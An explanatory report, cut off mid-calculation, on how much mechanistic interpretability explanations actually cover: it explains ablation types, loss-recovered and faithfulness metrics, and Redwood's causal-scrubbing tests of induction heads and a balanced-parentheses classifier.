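# Partial mechanistic explanations presented as complete accounts

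## How researchers measure what an explanation covers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network produces its output by studying its internal parts. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the research concerns language models. Nobody designs their inner workings, because developers set up a training process that determines the values of the model's numerical weights. A finished explanation might be a diagram of a few dozen parts, with a sentence or two on what each does.

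Mechanistic explanations usually account for only part of a model's computation. Many authors acknowledge this and report how much their explanation covers. Others who repeat the finding tend to leave out that number and present a partial account of one behaviour as the way the model works. In this report, coverage means how much of a behaviour or computation an explanation accounts for.

### The parts of a language model

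A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer then adds something to that vector. Rai and colleagues write the update for one token as

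h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and f(l) that of its MLP layer. The running total h is the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel: each part reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Since everything is a sum, a part in the second layer can directly affect one in the twentieth, which makes it hard to say where one mechanism stops and another begins.

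Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then brings over a weighted mix of what the stream holds at those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and multiplies by another matrix. The values in the middle are called its neurons. The numbers any of these parts produces on a given input are called its activations.

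Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts text. At each position, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over a body of text. A lower loss means better predictions. A 90% probability on the right token gives a loss of about 0.1, and a 1% probability gives about 4.6.

To explain a behaviour mechanistically, researchers pick out some of these parts, say what each one computes and claim that together they produce the behaviour. The chosen parts and the connections between them form a circuit. The claim covers how the model produces its outputs as well as the outputs themselves. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs from those whose intermediate steps also match the model's. In *Open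 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. This is a very high standard, and they thought the field still had a long way to go.

### Ablation

The basic tool for testing such claims is ablation, in which researchers overwrite the activation of some part of the model as it runs and see what happens to the output. Three kinds of replacement are common.

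- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the part's average activation over some set of inputs.
- Resampling ablation puts in the activation that the part had on a different input.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) argues for resampling, which replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input. When researchers call a part irrelevant to a task, they usually mean that it carries no information about the current input that the task needs, not that the model would run just as well without it. Resampling tests that claim directly, because the replacement is an ordinary activation with no link to the current input. Zeros or an average may be something the later layers never met in training, so the output can get worse or better for reasons unrelated to the claim.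 Chan and colleagues also imagine a model with a backup part that takes over whenever a main part outputs nothing. Zeroing the main part triggers the backup, which makes the main part look useless. Resampling the main part doesn't trigger the backup, so the output gets worse and researchers can see that the part matters.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained with most of their weights at zero, uses mean ablation rather than resampling. The researchers acknowledge that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", the stricter test that Chan and colleagues built on resampling. They also found in early experiments that activation patching, which pastes in activations from another prompt, made good scores easier to get and yielded less satisfying circuits. These findings seem to conflict, since causal scrubbing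 and activation patching both take replacement activations from other inputs. The difference probably depends on how similar those inputs are to the original. Activations from a prompt that differs in only one name preserve most of the original information, while those from a random passage of text preserve very little.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, doubt that there is a single right choice of ablation. One of their examples is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its mechanism is known. At each position it outputs the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the characters. These are the same in every input, so resampling the connection changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Zeroing it removes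 the positions and the model fails, so the connection is included. By choosing an ablation, the researcher implicitly decides whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

To test a whole explanation, researchers usually leave the parts it names working normally, ablate the rest and compare the result with the intact model. But when Miller and colleagues tabulated the procedures of seven earlier circuit studies, they found no two alike. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) still treats the result's dependence on the type of ablation as something to measure separately for each set of heads.

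### From losses to a percentage

Researchers measure the model's loss with only the explained part left working. A raw loss is hard to interpret, so they convert it into a share of the gap between a bad reference loss, which counts as 0%, and the original model's loss, which counts as 100%.

loss recovered = (reference loss − loss under the explanation) / (reference loss − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 5.0 with everything relevant ablated, and 2.6 with only the explained part working. The explanation then recovers 2.4 of a possible 3.0, or 80%. The table gives variations on these invented numbers.

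| Original loss | Reference loss | Loss under the explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 90% |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 40% |
| 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 | −20% |
| 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 110% |

In the first three rows, the explanation and its performance stay the same, but the score rises from 40% to 90% because the reference changes. A reference that performs worse makes any explanation look better. Chan and colleagues, for instance, use the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs, which is worse than the loss from guessing sensibly without seeing the input. They warn that their percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treat it as an aid for comparing hypotheses.

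The fourth row is negative because a disturbed model can do worse than the reference, for example by making confident wrong predictions. A score above 100%, as in the last row, means some of the ablated parts were hurting performance on the test inputs. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses the same formula with a task score instead of the loss. It does not clip values above 100%, which it calls overshoot, and it counts a circuit as faithful at 85% or higher. That threshold is a convention, and changing the zero point could move a circuit above or below it.

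Even a score of "80% recovered" can sound better than it is. Here the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.6, so the typical probability assigned to the right token falls from about 13.5% to about 7.4%, little more than half its original value.

The runs used to score a circuit also have to be comparable. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the intact model, a model with every attention head and MLP neuron ablated, and a model with only the non-circuit MLP neurons from layer 16 onward ablated. The third run keeps all attention heads and earlier neurons intact, so some of the gap it recovers between the first two runs may come from parts outside the circuit. The score is best read as measuring how well the circuit accounts for the later MLP neurons' contribution when the rest of the model is intact.

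### Faithfulness, KL divergence and FVU

Faithfulness, one of several measures related to loss recovered, is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's score on a task. It is usually calculated in the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, divides the circuit's gain over a fully ablated model by the intact model's gain. Faithfulness does not capture anything the chosen score leaves out, including whether each part does the job that the researchers assigned to it. Averaging also hides variation across prompts, since a circuit that recovers 160% on half the prompts and 40% on the other half averages 100%. Miller and colleagues found that one of the best-known circuits in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, matched the full model on average but was far off on many individual prompts.

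KL divergence measures how far one next-token distribution is from another. It is the average, weighted by the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each token. It detects changes that the loss misses, such as a reshuffle among the wrong answers, but it doesn't measure how either distribution was produced or whether either is right. It has no upper limit, so a value of 0.3 means little without something to compare it with. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computes it only at the last position of the prompt, so the score excludes predictions at earlier positions. Chan and colleagues preferred to compare average losses. They argued that matching the full distribution would require researchers to explain the model's noise as well, and that even a perfect match would not prove a claim about the internals.

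The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) applies to activations, not predictions. It is the squared error of a reconstruction divided by the variance of the original activations. Researchers use it mainly for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. An FVU of 0.1 means the reconstruction misses a tenth of the variance. FVU doesn't measure whether the model needed that tenth. A faint signal adds almost nothing to the variance, but later layers may still depend on it.

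### Three kinds of gap

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. An explanation can fall short at any of these steps.

Researchers may leave components out of an explanation. The standard design is good at catching this because it ablates the omitted components, and the score drops if they mattered. But it can miss omitted components whose effects cancel. Chan and colleagues describe a head that adds 10 to a token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), while a second head subtracts 3 and other parts add 3. If everything except the first head is ablated, the total is still 10, so the explanation gets a perfect score despite missing two mechanisms. Chan and colleagues did not expect exact cancellation to be common, although it could easily arise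 if researchers keep adding helpful parts to a circuit until the total comes out right.

Researchers may also name a component but describe it only roughly. Suppose a head is labeled "attends to the previous token" but does so only four times out of five. An ordinary ablation test leaves that head fully intact, including its behavior in the fifth case, so the loose description doesn't affect the result. Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that ablations are suited to testing which components matter, but much less to testing what information each one processes. To test the description, researchers have to disturb the head in every way the description permits, for instance by swapping its activations between two inputs that should be equivalent for that head if the description is correct.

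The last kind of gap is untested inputs. Gauderis and colleagues stress that faithfulness is always relative to a set of data. Most circuits come from a narrow family of prompts. Li and Subramani measured how well circuits carry over between prompts even within one task. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and measured how much of it consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the prompts. With one of their two methods of finding circuits, the median was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. A list of neurons that is accurate for one arithmetic problem may therefore be of little use for the next.

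### Why a score of 100% can explain nothing

The hypothesis that everything in the model matters scores 100%, because it permits no ablation and the loss under the explanation therefore equals the original loss. Chan and colleagues use this trivial hypothesis to set the top of their scale and its opposite, that nothing matters, to set the bottom at 0%. Gauderis and colleagues give a similar example for single components, any of which can be described as "a mathematical function", a description that is valid but uninformative.

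A circuit that keeps half the model will usually score better than one that keeps a fiftieth, but it explains less. Chan and colleagues therefore consider specificity, or how much the hypothesis claims, alongside the score. A more specific hypothesis permits more interventions, which gives it more ways to fail, so a score of 75% for a specific hypothesis can be worth more than 95% for a vague one. Gauderis and colleagues propose looking for the shortest explanation that reaches a minimum level of faithfulness, but they leave the user to choose that minimum. Researchers have not agreed on how much of the score to give up for a simpler explanation.

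Comparing a circuit with random parts of the model helps a little. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100. But this kind of test is easy to pass, as Li and Subramani's results show. Using six tasks and five models, they ran the test in reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing random parts of the same number and type. But when the parts were heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. (With their second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points.) The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which the models seem to need for nearly everything. A circuit like that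 passes the test because the model needs it, but it reveals little about how the model does the task in question.

A figure such as "90% recovered" is hard to use until a reader knows who claimed what, what they measured, which baseline counted as zero and what remained unexplained. Readers can easily overlook who made the claim. People who cite a test often claim something different from what the people who ran it claimed, and only the original claim is based on a measurement.

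## Induction heads in a two-layer language model

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in 2021, and they have become the textbook example of a circuit. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, used a small language model to test the simple account of how induction heads work. The account explained about a third of what the heads contributed to the model's predictions.

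### The simple account

An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. The weight it gives to an earlier position depends on how well the current query matches the key there. Queries and keys therefore determine where the head attends, and values determine what information it retrieves.

In a story about a Mr. Dursley, the model receives the name as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". When the text later reads "Mrs. Durs", the model has to predict "ley". On the simple account, two heads in different layers make this prediction together.

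1. At the first "ley", a head in the earlier layer (a previous-token head) copies in the information that "urs" came just before.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head's query represents "urs". It matches the key at the first "ley", because that key now carries the information about "urs".
3. The value at that position represents "ley", so the induction head raises the probability of "ley".

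This amounts to three claims about the induction head. Its queries come only from the current token's embedding (the vector that the model assigns to a token before the first layer). Its keys come only from the previous-token head. Its values come only from the embedding of the token it attends to.

### What Anthropic claimed

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads may be responsible for most of the in-context learning in large transformers. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, which they measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed.

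"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and graded its evidence by model size. In small attention-only models, which have no MLP layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The paper had no such ablations for the large models, and it rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in them as "medium" and correlational.

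None of this depends on the simple account being the whole mechanism. Olsson and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour, as heads that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one and make that token more likely. They described the circuit with a previous-token head as the most basic form. They wrote that other induction heads could match on more than one preceding token, and that GPT-2 seemed to have a second mechanism that works with positions.

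From other passages, a reader could reasonably draw the stronger conclusion that the three steps were more or less the whole explanation, at least in a model with two layers. Olsson and colleagues wrote that the 2021 work had given a "near-complete account" of how one- and two-layer attention-only models function. They also wrote that in those models, the match between the current token and the token before each earlier position drives the attention pattern of every induction head.

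*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood, attributes part of the confusion to the use of two definitions. Anthropic's mechanistic definition applies to toy models and its behavioural definition to larger ones, and people who cite the papers don't always acknowledge the difference. Researchers still use the behavioural test as a stand-in for the mechanism. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) grants that one should in principle identify induction heads mechanistically, but selects them by a prefix-matching score, which measures how much a head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. The score is a sensible way to find the heads, but it doesn't show how a head computes its queries and keys.

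### How causal scrubbing works

Redwood's test of the mechanism used causal scrubbing, which lists the swaps an explanation permits and then makes as many of them as it can. Chan and colleagues introduce the procedure with a toy model whose inputs include three numbers. Parts A, B and C of the model all feed into part D. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is above 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't matter.

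1. Researchers write the model as a graph of computations. They may rewrite it, for instance by splitting one part into a sum of two, as long as the output stays the same on every input.
2. They write the hypothesis as a smaller graph and pair each of its nodes with a part of the model. Parts left without a partner are unimportant under the hypothesis.
3. They draw a random input from the dataset and work backwards from the output.
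4. For each important part, they draw a new input that agrees with the old one on whatever the part supposedly represents. If the first number was 5, A can run on an input whose first number is 8, whatever the second and third numbers are.
5. For the unimportant parts feeding into a node, they draw any input at all. These parts share a single draw, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the researchers had drawn a layer as one part or as many.
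6. They repeat this until they reach the inputs, compute the output from the mixture and record the loss. Then they average over many draws and compare the result with the intact model's loss.

By the end, different paths through the model are running on different inputs. If the hypothesis is right, this should do no harm, because every swap kept the information that matters. If the loss goes up, the swaps destroyed something the model was using. (A good result doesn't prove the hypothesis, since some false hypotheses also pass.)

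For induction heads, the Redwood researchers needed only a simple version of this. Most of their hypotheses listed which paths into the induction heads matter. They ran those paths on the real text and all the rest on a single randomly chosen text.

### Testing the simple account

The model had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs. It was a different network from Anthropic's small models, which had twelve heads per layer. The researchers identified two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first by looking at attention patterns.

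The researchers tested the model on web text, but only on predictions that came right after certain tokens. They chose these tokens by comparing two simple ways of guessing the next one. One used only how often each pair of tokens occurs in general, while the other also favoured whatever had followed the same token earlier in the text. They kept the tokens for which the second method did better on average. Because they selected by token, not by whether induction gave the right answer in each case, the test also includes many cases where induction doesn't help. The selection still favours the explanation of the heads, and the same experiments recovered less of the loss when run on all tokens.

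On the chosen tokens, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on another text, the loss rose to 0.213. They reported every result as a share of this 0.053 difference, which is the heads' contribution, with 0.213 as 0% and 0.160 as 100%. The 0.213 baseline is much stricter than the shuffled labels that Chan and colleagues use for their general measure. The percentages also apply only to the two heads, because the rest of the model ran normally throughout. A score of 100% would mean that the researchers had found everything the two heads depend on for these predictions, but it would not cover the other six heads in their layer.

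The researchers first tested the three claims one at a time.

- With only token embeddings feeding the values, the model recovered 90%.
- With only the previous-token head feeding the keys, it recovered 79%. This was a strict version of the claim, in which the head passed on real information from the previous position alone and took its attention pattern from the other text.
- With only token embeddings feeding the queries, it recovered 51%.

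Under all three restrictions together, the model recovered 35% of the 0.053 difference in loss, or about 0.019, which left a loss of about 0.194. When the induction heads worked only as the simple account describes, the model was closer to having no useful induction heads (0.213) than to its normal performance (0.160).

The three claims score 90%, 79% and 51% separately but only 35% together because each separate test leaves the head's other two inputs undisturbed. When only the values are tested, for example, the head still attends to the right places because its queries and keys are intact, and the score is 90%. In the joint test, the head attends to the wrong place more often, and even when it attends to the right place it copies slightly wrong information, so the errors compound. Multiplying the three separate scores gives 36%, close to the joint result. The researchers didn't propose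 multiplication as a rule, but it also came within about a percentage point of the joint score for every later hypothesis they tested.

A researcher who had tested only the values could truthfully have reported 90%, and readers could easily have mistaken this for a score for the whole account. The claim about queries already looked doubtful on its own.

### Improving the explanation

The researchers then revised the hypothesis five times. The last column of the table converts each joint score back into an approximate loss.

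| What the hypothesis allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| Also, the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| Also, several first-layer heads left unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
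| Some of those heads approximated by a simple rule, the others scrubbed again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |
| Also, a rule for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 0.166 |

Many first-layer heads give some of their attention to the current token. This alters the token's vector in a predictable way before it reaches the second layer, and the induction heads have presumably learned to read the altered version. The researchers therefore let all the first-layer heads contribute, but took their attention patterns from the other text so that only their typical effect got through. This change raised the score from 35% to 62% and was nearly enough to account for the values.

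The researchers next allowed for longer matches. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier text, which is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone. When they let the queries and keys use the current token and the two before it, the joint score rose to 76%. Of the combinations of positions they tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

Much of the remaining gap came from first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one passage, for instance, such a head also attends to all the earlier instances. Because a first-layer head reads plain token embeddings, it gets the same output from an earlier copy as from the current token. But the positions of the copies differ from text to text, so an attention pattern from another text makes the head attend to unrelated words. When the researchers left these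 same-token heads and the previous-token head unchanged, the score rose to 91%.

That is the highest score in the table, but it came from testing less. The hypothesis no longer specifies what the heads left alone compute or which positions they use. This brings it somewhat closer to the trivial hypothesis that everything matters, which always scores 100%. The researchers were happy with the score but not with the lack of specificity.

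So the researchers made a testable claim about the same-token heads. If these heads only read the current token, it should be possible to replace each one with an imaginary head that attends only to the current token. The researchers split each head's output into the output of that imaginary head and a remainder. They computed the first part from the real text and took the remainder from the other text. The induction heads' queries scored 97%, one point below their score with the same-token heads left alone, so they hardly depend on anything else the same-token heads do.

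The joint score still fell to 86%. Almost all of the drop came from the keys, whose score fell from 97% to 91%, rather than from the claim about the same-token heads. For the keys, the researchers had gone back to the stricter treatment from the 76% hypothesis, which took the previous-token head's attention pattern from the other text.

The 86% hypothesis is the better explanation, even though it scores lower. It describes what several heads pass on, it passed a test that could have refuted that description, and its shortfall points to the part that researchers still understood poorly. How large a drop in score is acceptable for a more specific claim is a matter of judgment, though. If the score had fallen to 50%, the extra detail would have done little to make up for it.

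The researchers then examined that poorly understood part. The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I", and at a full stop it tends to attend more than usual to the full stop itself. They wrote a crude rule that sorted positions into typical and atypical ones, based on a handful of quotation marks and common words, and allowed swaps of the head's attention only between positions of the same type. This raised the joint score to 89%, even though they called the hypothesis "clearly somewhat wrong" because the head does quite different things at different atypical positions.

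Even at 89%, the hypothesis mostly describes where the information comes from. It identifies the heads and positions that supply the queries and keys, but not what counts as a match when the induction heads compare them. The researchers had said at the outset that they would not reach a fully specific or fully understandable hypothesis.

### Who overclaimed?

The Redwood researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the induction heads paper and asked them to guess how much of the loss it would recover. Their guesses were roughly right, and the numbers didn't much surprise the Redwood researchers either.

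This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic's researchers believed the simple account was complete and that Redwood proved them wrong. The evidence is thin, because Redwood didn't publish the guesses or say how many people made them, and people who hear about a test of their theory may lower their expectations. More importantly, the authors' private expectations didn't help readers, who saw the phrase "near-complete account" but not the estimate of about a third.

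A co-author of the 2021 paper later said in an online discussion that Anthropic's researchers had always thought induction heads could match several tokens, and objected to people citing Redwood's results as evidence against the earlier work. Both papers describe more complex induction heads, which supports this. But the co-author also conceded that the team had misunderstood the particular heads in its two-layer model because of a bug in the code that measured how strongly heads in different layers interact. This mistake was separate from how readers interpreted the simple account, and the 2021 paper now carries a correction.

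My reading would be too generous if I stopped there, because the account's status after the test is disputed.

 

*Some common confusion about induction heads* calls the simple mechanism probably the best short description of what these heads do, meaning that no other single set of paths is likely to recover more of the loss. Its author was unsure whether the description is "mostly true but missing details" or covers "only a small part of what's going on". A score of 35% fits either view. The refinements somewhat favour the first, because longer matches and slightly altered token vectors extend the same idea and recovered much of what was missing.

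Later accounts repeat the short description. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents induction heads as the prototypical circuit and defines them by the exact-match rule, with a previous-token head supplying the keys. It adds that the circuit has "at least" two heads and "typically" works this way, but these qualifications are easy to miss and don't indicate how large the gap is.

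### What determines where induction heads attend

In Redwood's results, most of the gap comes from the queries and keys, and later research has found several things there that the simple account leaves out.

How strongly an induction head responds also depends on the length of the match. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some induction heads respond to long repeated passages and others to short ones, which helps explain why models have so many heads that seem to do the same job. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that all 13 heads it examined respond more strongly to longer matches, some of them about ten times as strongly to two matching tokens as to one. It also found that classic single-token induction accounts for under 2% of all attention on ordinary prose. This figure isn't comparable with Redwood's 35%, which is a share of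 the loss, because a small amount of attention can have a large effect on a prediction.

The match can also be approximate. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can weight earlier contexts by their similarity to the current one. Counting exact matches is the special case in which the attention weights are very large. The proof concerns what such a circuit can compute, so it doesn't show how much a given language model relies on approximate matching. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) describes a circuit that departs further from the simple account. It uses evidence from the text so far to choose how far back to copy from, whereas the standard circuit always follows the same matching rule.

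In larger models, induction heads can match on meaning or sound. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy the meanings of whole words, and finds a few in each model that seem to do both. The heads that copy meanings also help translate words. Olsson and colleagues had already reported an induction head that translates between languages, and guessed that such heads match on more abstract features.

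In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced one case of this in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. They broke the attention score down into interactions between features, which are directions in the model's activations that stand for recognisable properties. They found a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line on the query side, and one for a line break after such a sound on the key side. The head then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. This resembles Redwood's much smaller model, where the explanation of the values was nearly complete after one revision, but the queries and keys took much longer.

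Another complication is that the circuit can include several heads of each type. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model on a small artificial task and found three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. The model got about 98% of answers right both with only its strongest induction head working and with only that head removed. Removing heads one at a time would have made most of them look useless.

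*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for explaining attention patterns through the features in queries and keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still described the field as lacking tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Luger and colleagues based their account of the rhyming head on features they read off individual examples. They did not measure how much of the head's effect on the loss those features recover, so nobody can yet say whether their account explains more of that head than the simple account explained of Redwood's.

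## A classifier of balanced parentheses

The Redwood researchers also tried causal scrubbing on an easier target, a small transformer that only decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, meaning that every opening parenthesis has its own closing one after it. They chose a task that a short algorithm can solve because they wanted as complete an explanation as possible. They used the test to check an account of the model they already had from earlier, unpublished work. The most detailed version of that account recovered 72% of the loss, about twice the score of the simple account of induction heads. However, that result is still worse than a guess that ignores the string.

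### The model and the algorithm

The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and every position can attend to both earlier and later positions. It reads strings of up to 40 parentheses and gives its answer at a marker at the start of the string. The researchers tested it only on randomly generated strings, about 26% of which were balanced, and left out a set of trickier strings on which it performs poorly. On the random strings, its accuracy is 99.99% and its loss is 0.0003.

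The algorithm they attributed to it works from right to left, keeping a running height that goes up by 1 at each ")" and down by 1 at each "(". A balanced string must pass two tests.

- The count test requires the height to be zero at the left end, which means the string has equal numbers of both parentheses.
- The horizon test requires the height never to drop below zero, which means no "(" lacks a later ")" to close it.

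| String | Heights, from right to left | Count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | pass | pass |
|)) | 1, 2, 3, 2 | fail | pass |
|)( | −1, 0, 1, 0 | pass | fail |
| )(() | 1, 0, −1, 0 | pass | fail |

The last string starts with a closing parenthesis, so it can't be balanced. Because any such string fails at least one of the two tests, an algorithm doesn't need to check the first parenthesis separately, but the model seems to do so anyway.

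According to the researchers, the model works with proportions instead of heights. Head 0.0 (the first head in the first layer, counting from zero) spreads its attention roughly evenly over the current position and those to its right. It writes in one direction for "(" and in almost exactly the opposite direction for ")", so its output at each position encodes the share of parentheses from there to the end that are opening ones. The string fails the horizon test if this share is above one half anywhere, and passes the count test if it is exactly one half at the first parenthesis. The MLPs in the first two layers turn these shares into yes-or-no answers. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the count result to the opening marker, while head 2.1 carries the horizon result for the whole string.

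The researchers could see that this wasn't quite right even without causal scrubbing. They plotted how far heads 2.0 and 2.1 pushed the answer on many strings. The horizon test should not affect head 2.0, but the head pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that failed only that test.

### What the hypotheses recovered

The researchers started with a claim about three heads and then made it more accurate or more specific.

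| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matters (intact model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing matters (shuffled outputs) | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |
| A: heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: as A, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| C: as B, and these two heads rely on head 0.0 at the first parenthesis | 0.55 | 87% | 88% |
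| D: as B, and head 2.1 checks the horizon position by position | 0.97 | 85% | 77% |
| E: as D, with a correction to the shares | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| F: the detailed claims about both tests together | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |

Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis. Hypothesis A leaves out this condition and still scores 88%. When the real string is balanced, A permits running head 2.0 on any other string with equal counts of open and close parentheses, including ")(()". The head responds to the first parenthesis of that string by pushing towards "unbalanced", which raises the loss. Hypothesis B forbids this swap, and under B the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. Unlike A, B permits running head 2.0 on ")(()" when the real string is unbalanced. If the head ignored the first parenthesis, this swap should have raised the loss on unbalanced strings,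 but that loss fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.18.

The 88% alone would have given no particular reason to look for a missing condition. The incomplete and full conditions give the same result on most strings in the dataset, so most of the permitted swaps don't hurt performance. A correct description of slightly noisy heads could just as easily produce 88%. The researchers found the gap because their earlier work had already pointed to it. They warned that causal scrubbing barely lowers the score of a hypothesis that names a close correlate of the real feature, and they expected all of their own claims to be off in this way.

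Hypothesis C is more specific about where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information, and the score drops back to 88%. In a control experiment, the researchers fed these two heads the output of head 0.0 on a random string, and the score was still 84%. The claim that head 0.0 supplies the count is central to the account, but it adds only about four points to the score.

The detailed claim about head 2.1 is tested much more strictly. The researchers draw the head's input separately for every position in the string, up to 40 of them, and the head outputs "unbalanced" if it finds a failure at any one. A single misleading position can therefore flip the answer. If 2% of draws were misleading (an invented figure), a string with 40 positions would contain at least one about 55% of the time. Hypothesis D scored 77%, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings, partly because head 0.0 also attends somewhat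 to positions on its left. Correcting the shares for this raised the score to 84%.

With both sets of detailed claims included, the loss was 1.22, roughly the sum of the losses from the two halves. The researchers concluded that their account was "subtly incorrect in several ways." They thought it probably left out a route they had assumed was unimportant, in which head 1.1 seems to detect some horizon failures and pass them on to head 2.0. They didn't present the account as complete, and they wrote that scores in this test can be compared with one another but are never obviously good or bad.

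### Worse than a constant guess

The 72% depends heavily on scoring a loss of 4.30 as zero. That is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the strings. The intact model is nearly always certain of its answer, so when shuffling gives a string the wrong output, that output typically assigns the true answer a probability below 1 in 10,000.

Someone who knows only that 26% of the strings are balanced can do far better by giving the same answer every time, namely a 26% chance of "balanced". The loss of that constant guess is

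−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

With the constant guess as the reference, hypothesis F scores

(0.573 − 1.22) / (0.573 − 0.0003) ≈ −1.13

or about −113%. Of the hypotheses in the table, only B clearly beats the constant guess, with a score of 48%. A and C come out at 9% and 4%, too close to zero to distinguish from it given the sampling error, and E comes out at −19%.

One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment under their own write-up, compared the constant guess to a rock, and said that they probably should have included it in the table. In the same comment, the researcher defended the result on the grounds that causal scrubbing runs the parts of the model on other real strings, so their activations vary as much as usual and the model stays as confident as usual. Its mistakes are therefore penalized heavily, even if its answers still carry a lot of information. The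 researcher expected that a simple rescaling of the scrubbed model's outputs, fitted to the data, would do much better than the constant guess.

The comment reports no such experiment, but the accuracy figures allow a rough check. Under hypothesis F the model is right 82% of the time, whereas always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. Suppose one keeps the model's yes-or-no answers and attaches a confidence of 82% to each. The loss becomes

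−(0.82 × ln 0.82 + 0.18 × ln 0.18) ≈ 0.47

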